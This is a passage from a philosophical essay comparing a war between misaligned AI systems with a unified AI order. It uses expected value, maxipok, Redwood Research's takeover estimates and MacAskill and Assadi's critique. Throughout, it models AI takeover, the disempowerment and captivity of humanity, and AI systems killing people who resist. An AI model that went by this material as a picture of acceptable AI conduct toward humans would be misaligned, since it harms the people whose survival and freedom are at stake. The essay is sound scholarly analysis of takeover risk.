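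Redwood Research's estimate also covers every kind of misaligned takeover, including one by several competing systems. A unified order would largely remove some of the causes of death it includes, such as an uncontrolled industrial race. The figure for a unified order should therefore be somewhat lower than 25%, but probably not as low as the table's 10%, since competition is only one of several dangers on the list. Even if the unified order had the full 25% chance of extinction, with a 74.9% chance of disempowered survival and a 0.1% chance of flourishing, it would still beat the war by 75% to 30% on the inclusive reading.

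That comparison leaves out the deaths of half the people now alive, because maxipok ignores disasters that leave humanity's long-term prospects unchanged. The distribution of deaths across possible takeovers does matter, because it affects the chance of extinction. There is reason to think a takeover would kill either fairly few people or everyone. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and an order that had been indifferent to them would then have a motive to remove them. Hospitals, power grids and food supplies can absorb a lot of damage, but once they fail, deaths may rise very quickly. If half of humanity died on average and every takeover killed either everyone or no one, the chance of extinction would be 50%, twice Redwood Research's figure. The inclusive reading would still favour unification, but by 50% to 30%.

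Redwood Research says that, on typical worldviews, whether extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% likely should probably not affect anyone's actions. That is reasonable advice for people deciding whether to prevent a takeover, which would be terrible either way. But the difference can reverse the verdict in the choice between war and unification. If the war's figures stay as they are in the table, the inclusive reading favours unification when the order has less than a 70% chance of killing everyone, and war when the chance is higher. An enormous decision would therefore depend on estimates that Redwood Research itself calls very speculative and describes as low-effort notes. Those estimates, like the reader's much lower odds of any concern for humans, are unmeasured judgements.

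Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the bleakest of the well-known views, stated in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Redwood Research finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. To represent a view like Yudkowsky and Soares's, suppose that a unified order had a 0.1% chance of human flourishing, a 0.9% chance of disempowered survival and a 99% chance of extinction. The war in the table would then give humanity the better chance on both readings, by 3% to 0.1% on the strict reading and by 30% to 1% on the inclusive one. Whether captivity is acceptable would hardly matter to the comparison, because captivity would be so unlikely.

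That comparison is slightly biased toward war, because someone who expects a peaceful AI government to kill everyone should expect the same of a government that has just won a war. In the table, twenty-four of the thirty surviving populations end up under such a government. If it spared only 1% of those populations, the war's chance of disempowered survival would fall from 27% to about 3.2%. War would then have about a 6.2% chance of an OK outcome on the inclusive reading, still well above the unified order's 1%.

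The fighting might also be deadlier if the systems were as indifferent to humans as this view supposes. With the other assumptions unchanged, war remains the better choice on the inclusive reading as long as humans have more than about a 4.8% chance of surviving the fighting. If they had only a 3% chance, war would offer a 0.3% chance of flourishing and about a 0.6% chance of an OK outcome on the inclusive reading. War would still be the better choice on the strict reading, but the unified order would again be better on the inclusive reading because it would have a 1% chance of letting anyone live.

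## Where the rule and expected value part

Every verdict so far assumes premise 1, that someone with impersonal concern for humanity should maximize the probability of an OK outcome. Bostrom derived that rule from expected value, so a natural test is whether the two still agree when the choice is between AI war and AI unification. The test requires assigning a value to disempowered survival, which applying maxipok does not.

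### The break-even value of captivity

Let extinction have a value of 0 and human flourishing a value of 1, and let v be the average value of disempowered survival on the same scale. The expected value of a future is then f + v·d, and war has the higher expected value if:

f_W − f_U > v(d_U − d_W)

In the illustrative case, the left side is 0.029 and the bracket is 0.629, so war is better if v is below about 4.6%. The credence c, a person's degree of belief that captivity is acceptable, had the same threshold because the arithmetic is the same, but c and v mean different things. Someone could be certain that captivity is an existential catastrophe (c = 0) and still think it worth a tenth as much as flourishing.

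The threshold can also be understood as a gamble. Choosing the war over the unified order lowers the probability of captivity by 62.9 percentage points, and raises the probability of flourishing by 2.9 points and of extinction by 60. This is like offering a captive humanity a 4.6% chance of flourishing and a 95.4% chance of extinction. Anyone who would advise the captives to refuse values their captivity at more than 4.6% of flourishing.

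| Value of captivity (v) | Unified AI order | AI war | Better by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.030 | War, by 0.029 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.033 | War, by 0.023 |
| 10% | 0.091 | 0.057 | Unification, by 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.451 | 0.165 | Unification, by 0.286 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.300 | Unification, by 0.600 |

Maxipok always favors war on the strict reading (top row) and unification on the inclusive reading (bottom row). If captivity is worth 10%, the strict reading therefore favors war even though unification has the higher expected value. If captivity is worth 1%, the inclusive reading favors unification even though war has more than three times the expected value.

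Captivity can outweigh a chance of freedom when it is worth only 10%, or even 5%, as much as flourishing, because under the unified order it is 899 times as likely as flourishing. At v = 1%, captivity still contributes about nine times as much to that order's expected value as flourishing does. Treating a nearly worthless outcome as worthless is harmless only when that outcome is not vastly more likely than the outcomes people hope for.

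Expected value also handles the two awkward cases that came up when the rule was first applied. The harsher war, with a 0.11% chance of flourishing and otherwise certain extinction, beats the unified order only if v is below about 0.011%. The war with an 89% chance of flourishing and an 11% chance of extinction beats the unified order unless v is above about 98.9%.

### A safer world that is worse

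MacAskill and Assadi give a simpler example of maxipok going wrong, called Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. If the world's governments unite under a strong central authority, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government permanently reduces cultural and moral diversity and increases authoritarian control, which makes civilization 5% less valuable at every later time. A 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe, so under maxipok the governments should unite. Yet uniting lowers the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of the value of a free and safe civilization.

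To separate the two effects, the paper compares an action x with a baseline b, in which a person wastes the time or money they control. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids one.

Overall impact = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term is called existential impact and the second trajectory impact. If governments do nothing in the baseline, the world government has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

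The same split shows what the inclusive reading leaves out when captivity is worth 1%. With unification as the baseline, P_b is 0.9 and K_b is about 0.011, because nearly all the OK outcomes involve captivity. For war, P_x is 0.3 and K_x is 0.109.

Existential impact of war: (0.3 − 0.9) × 0.0111 ≈ −0.007

Trajectory impact of war: 0.3 × (0.109 − 0.0111) ≈ +0.029

War makes an OK outcome only a third as likely but makes the average OK outcome almost ten times as valuable. Together, these effects give war the advantage of 0.023 in the table above.

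The sizes of the two terms depend on the baseline. If war is the baseline, unification has an existential impact of about +0.065 and a trajectory impact of about −0.088. The sum still favours war by 0.023, but the benefit of preventing extinction now looks ten times larger, because the formula multiplies it by the higher average value of the OK outcomes after a war. Neither term is therefore very informative on its own.

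On the strict reading, all OK outcomes are cases of flourishing, so K is 1 in both futures, the trajectory impact is zero and the existential impact of war is +0.029 whatever the value of v. But the formula leaves out any value inside the catastrophe class. If captivity is worth 10%, the missing term is 0.1 × (0.27 − 0.899), or about −0.063, which turns war's apparent gain of 0.029 into a loss of 0.034. The formula therefore measures expected value only if existential catastrophes are worth close to nothing.

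### Whether decent futures become excellent ones

Such losses would be negligible if Dichotomy were true. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that the difference intelligent life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters, at or near zero or at some high value, and that no action can move outcomes outside them. They quote Bostrom's view that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many roughly equally plausible scenarios vary continuously in how good they are. Dichotomy looks doubtful at first sight, because a dictator with a permanently stable regime could presumably make the future as bad as possible, as good as possible or anything in between.

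One defence draws on Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilizations would move toward the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive might even avoid hearing them, to keep their original preferences.

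An economic argument for convergence treats a person's satisfaction as S(x) + M(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral ends. S flattens out as x grows, because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy, while M keeps rising steadily. A sufficiently rich person with even a weak wish to do good would then spend nearly everything on moral ends. However, some selfish wishes don't flatten out, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Others flatten out for each person but not for the group. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive stops wanting more once they are, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who do spend their fortunes on moral ends may also be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, fill the galaxies with temples to their god.

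The same reasoning implies that a misaligned order would keep humans captive. The AI systems might have a slight concern for humans that a single comfortable planet would satisfy, and a main goal that could use any amount of matter. As they grew richer, they would spend a smaller share of their wealth on people. Convergence among human civilizations would make freedom more valuable but would not improve captivity, since the captives would have no galaxies to use well.

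### How value grows with resources

The value of captivity depends mainly on whether value keeps growing as a civilization gets larger. If value is proportional to resources, v is the share of resources that captive humans hold, assuming they use them as well as free humans would. A captive humanity with one of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies mentioned in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* would have a v of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If it had one of the roughly 10²² star systems that MacAskill and Assadi count as accessible, v would be about 10⁻²². In the illustrative case, unification would be the better choice only if the captives had more than 184 million galaxies.

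On this view, expected value favours the war, as the strict reading does. It also favours the harsher war, unless the captives hold at least 445,000 galaxies. A person who counts value this way cannot object to maxipok for recommending near-certain extinction in exchange for an extra one-in-ten-thousand chance of freedom, because expected value recommends the same trade.

If value has an upper limit, a small civilization may already be close to it. MacAskill and Assadi consider a version of utilitarianism in which the value of the world always rises with total welfare but never passes a certain bound, as with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Suppose that value is tanh(w/s), where w is total welfare, one comfortable Earth has a welfare of 1, and s determines how quickly the curve levels off. A civilization that settled the universe would have a value of practically 1. If s is 1, a comfortable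 captivity on Earth has a value of tanh(1), or about 0.76, and unification is much better than war. If s is 1,000, the same captivity has a value of about 0.001, and war is better. The switch comes when s is about 22. An upper limit on value therefore supports choosing captivity only if it is low enough for a single planet to get a substantial part of the way there.

Intuitions about gambles can help locate the limit. MacAskill and Assadi report the intuition that nobody should give up a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of an even better future. This implies only that the utopia has at least 0.1% of the value of the best future, and 0.1% is well below the break-even value of 4.6%. The gamble in the AI case has a 4.6% chance of success. Many people would presumably refuse that gamble too if they had to give up the utopia. But comfortable captives lack some of what makes it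 a utopia, including the choice to live beyond the Earth, so a person could refuse to gamble the utopia but be willing to gamble the captivity.

MacAskill and Assadi don't think a limit on value can save Dichotomy, partly because the limit would have to lie in a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilizations to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already, or else there would be little to gain from protecting the future. They also object that if value has a limit, what people ought to do today depends on how well things went in ancient societies or are going in alien ones. This seems absurd, and in the AI case it would mean that nobody could choose between war and unification without taking a view on how many happy aliens there are.

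They add that if there are very many aliens, any difference humanity can make is small compared with the total, and over small changes a curve is nearly a straight line. Value would then be proportional to resources in practice. Whether this follows depends on the shape of the curve. If value is w/(w + 1), captivity on Earth is worth half as much as the settled universe when nobody else exists. With aliens whose total welfare is 10³⁰, captivity is worth only about 10⁻²² as much as settling 10²² star systems. But with tanh and s equal to 1, the same aliens raise v from 0.76 to about 0.86. The aliens make everything humanity does count for less, but tanh levels off so sharply that the first planet still provides most of what humanity could add.

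### Whether the best uses of resources dwarf the rest

Dichotomy could also be true because nearly all the possible value lies in one especially good use of resources. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of that use "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, for instance, valorium might be whatever kind of computation generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that used the stars' resources for almost anything else would be nearly worthless compared with one that turned them into valorium. In their precise version of the claim, the other positive uses likely to occur would average less than a thousandth of the value of the near-best ones.

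Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this doesn't show that the best use of matter is far better than a typical one. That depends on how good the likely uses are, and future people will choose theirs deliberately. In the same way, General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is one.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described moments before epileptic seizures for which one might give up ten years. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight all rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may too, which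 would make extremes rarer. Both patterns could hold. Holding newborn twins is probably less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if holding a baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to compare ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives with three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years. Most people would presumably not find the three days clearly better, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best. But evolution shaped humans to survive rather than to be happy. An animal can lose all chance of having offspring within minutes but can't gain anything comparable that fast, which may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than rapturous joy.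 Other minds might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right, since nobody has observed such minds.

This defence of Dichotomy supports war less than it appears to. If only valorium matters, a free humanity that used its galaxies for anything else would belong in the low cluster along with the captives. The 3% chance of flourishing after a war would then overstate the chance of a good future, perhaps by a lot.

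### Divided space and divided opinions

MacAskill and Assadi think that Dichotomy probably fails even if one of these defences succeeds, because several groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If some make valorium and others don't, the future could have any fraction of the possible value, depending on how much each group holds. They also find it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much stronger attacker, given the vast distances, the difficulty of aiming across light years, and the defender's ability to put up clouds of dust and threaten to destroy what the attacker wants. Each group could then forever keep the territory it first acquired.

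That possibility changes the value of winning as well as the value of captivity. Flourishing requires only a substantial share of control over the future, and humans who stayed free after an AI war might have to leave most of space to the surviving systems. If value is proportional to resources and free humans hold a fifth of them in both futures, flourishing is worth 0.2 rather than 1, and the break-even value of captivity falls from 4.6% to about 0.9%. This makes unification easier to justify, although a v of 10⁻¹⁰ would still be far below the threshold.

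Expected value also depends on the size of the captives' share. If people under the unified order could bargain v up from 1% to 8%, the order's expected value would rise by about 0.063, more than twice the 2.9-point chance of freedom that the war adds. Neither reading of maxipok would count this as an improvement, because the people would still be captives, which is unacceptable on the strict reading and was already acceptable on the inclusive one.

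Uncertainty is the other general argument against Dichotomy. If someone is unsure whether futures fall into two clusters or spread out evenly, averaging the two views gives a distribution with plenty of futures in the middle. Uncertainty about v can be averaged in the same way. Suppose someone is 90% confident that value is proportional to resources, which makes v practically zero, and 10% confident in the bounded view, on which captivity is worth 0.76. The average is 0.076, so this person should choose unification, despite being fairly sure that war is better. A credence of just over 6% in the bounded view would be enough.

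But that average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on both views. MacAskill and Assadi list several other ways to compare moral theories, and there is no consensus on which is right or even whether such comparisons mean anything. One alternative is to assume that the theories assign the same value to some ordinary difference, such as the badness of a stubbed toe. If they assign the same value to a comfortable Earth, a settled universe is worth about 1.3 Earths on the bounded view and about 10²² Earths on the proportional view. The second number dominates any average, so v falls back to about 10⁻²², and war is the better choice even for someone who thinks the proportional view is only 10% likely.

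MacAskill and Assadi warn that comparisons of this kind lead to fanaticism. If a theory on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest can dominate a person's decisions merely by raising the stakes, then a theory on which they are a hundred thousand times better can dominate that one. People know too little about the matter to reasonably be a hundred times less confident in the second theory. On the next theory they are ten billion times better, and as the series continues, the expected value becomes larger than any finite number. A person who rejects this reasoning can't then use it to dismiss the captives.

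Someone could give up Dichotomy and still defend a rule like maxipok by arguing that only extinction has lasting effects, and that the effects of wars, dictatorships and cultural changes would all eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this would support a different rule, which is to maximize the chance that human-originating civilization survives. An AI takeover that killed every human would not end human-originating civilization, because the AI systems would carry it on. The rule would therefore give almost no reason to prefer one AI future over the other, except that a war might destroy the systems as well as the people. In this particular choice, captivity would not fade either, because disempowered survival is permanent by definition.

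### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

A defender of maxipok may object that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects to calling maxipok false. He regards it as a heuristic and says heuristics should be judged by how often they give good answers.

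MacAskill and Assadi attack the strong claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best in overall impact (perhaps 90% of the maximum) is also close to near-best in existential impact (perhaps 88%). The AI choice easily refutes this claim. If captivity is worth 1%, war is the better option overall but, on the inclusive reading, the worse one for avoiding catastrophe. But Cotton-Barratt says he might not have endorsed such a claim even when he broadly accepted maxipok. One counterexample shows only that better actions sometimes exist. Before discarding the rule, he would want practical guidance on how to find them, and an argument that people who followed it would do better than people who followed maxipok.

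In the AI case, maxipok is reliable when its strict and inclusive readings agree, because expected value then agrees with them. Expected value, f + v·d, is a straight line in v, the value of captivity. The strict reading compares the two futures at v = 0 and the inclusive reading compares them at v = 1, so a future that leads on both readings also leads at every value in between. We therefore don't need to know exactly what captivity is worth in such cases, including the bleak one in which a peaceful AI order almost always kills everyone and war leads on both readings. This guarantee holds only if captivity is worth the same in both futures and is neither worse than extinction nor better than flourishing.

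When the readings disagree, whether captivity counts as a catastrophe should depend on its value. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the MacAskill and Assadi paper that Forethought published, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction. Cotton-Barratt sets the threshold at a future less than 10% as good as it could have been. He finds it plausible that most things that could become locked in, with predictable long-term effects and a result short of the best, would leave the future below that threshold. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so a person who tried to avoid existential catastrophe would usually be improving the future in other ways too. He stresses "most", and accepts that there are exceptions.

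With the line at a tenth, maxipok does quite well in the illustrative case. It correctly chooses war when v is below 4.6%, since captivity is then a catastrophe, and unification when v is above 10%, since captivity is then OK. Between 4.6% and 10%, it wrongly chooses war, but loses at most about 0.034. If the line is at a half instead, it wrongly chooses war whenever v is between 4.6% and 50%, and can lose as much as 0.286.

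The good result with a threshold of a tenth is partly luck, though. Suppose war had a 30% chance of flourishing and a 27% chance of captivity. The break-even value would then be about 48%. At v = 20%, captivity would be above the threshold and count as OK, so the rule would choose unification, which would have a 90% chance of an OK outcome compared with 57% for war. But war would have almost twice the expected value, 0.354 compared with 0.181. No fixed threshold gets both cases right, because the break-even value depends on the chances of each outcome, and a definition of existential catastrophe can't vary with those chances.

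Two of maxipok's advantages matter little here. It saves people from having to estimate the value of every possible future, and rivals can agree not to end the world more easily than they can agree on what to do with it. But applying the rule already requires judging whether captivity is worth more or less than a tenth of flourishing, and someone who can judge that can usually tell whether it is worth more or less than 4.6% or 48%. When they can't, the expected values will normally be close.

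### Fates worse than extinction

The calculations so far assume that captivity is at least as good as extinction. But Bostrom allows that a catastrophe could be beneficial if it pre-empts a worse one, and extinction in a war might qualify if the captives of a unified order were sure to suffer terribly. If captivity in both futures were as bad as flourishing is good, so that v was −1, the unified order would have an expected value of about −0.90 and the war about −0.24. The war would also be better on the strict reading, but only because its chance of flourishing is 2.9 points higher. If the two futures had the same chance of flourishing, they would rank equally on that reading, even though the chance of torment would be 89.9% in the unified order and 27% in the war.

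The strict reading can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that captives of a peaceful order live lives that are neither good nor bad, while captives of the war's survivors suffer. The order's expected value is 0.001 and the war's is 0.03 − 0.27h, where h is how bad the suffering is relative to how good flourishing would be. The war is worse once h is above about 11%, but Maxipok on the strict reading still favors it, however large h is.

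There may be no limit to how bad the future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be. MacAskill and Assadi infer this from a choice about a future they call Common-sense Infernotopia, in which the whole solar system supports beings in agony. A new technology might prevent that future by bringing civilization to a painless end first, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many victims. They find it at least fairly plausible that a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad. In that case, the technology is worth using only if its chance of success is above 90%. (The paper's inequality appears to have the chances of success and failure reversed.)

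If a utopia in one solar system is already close to the best that can happen, while suffering gets worse in proportion to the resources behind it, then a universe optimized for suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who put the chance of that universe above one in 10²² would have to conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi count this against the attempt to defend maxipok with bounded value, since promoting extinction would go against the rule. For someone who held both assumptions anyway, the choice between AI war and AI unification would depend almost entirely on which was less likely to lead to suffering on that scale, and neither the 3% nor the 90% would matter.

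Bostrom sets such outcomes aside in his 2013 paper, except in a note. He writes there that humanity would ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia, in the fairly unlikely event that it decided after long and careful deliberation that a quick end was preferable to going on. He adds that having the means might be a benefit only if people had first become wise enough not to use them by mistake. People under a permanent AI order would have plenty of time to deliberate, but their ability to act on their conclusion would depend on the order.
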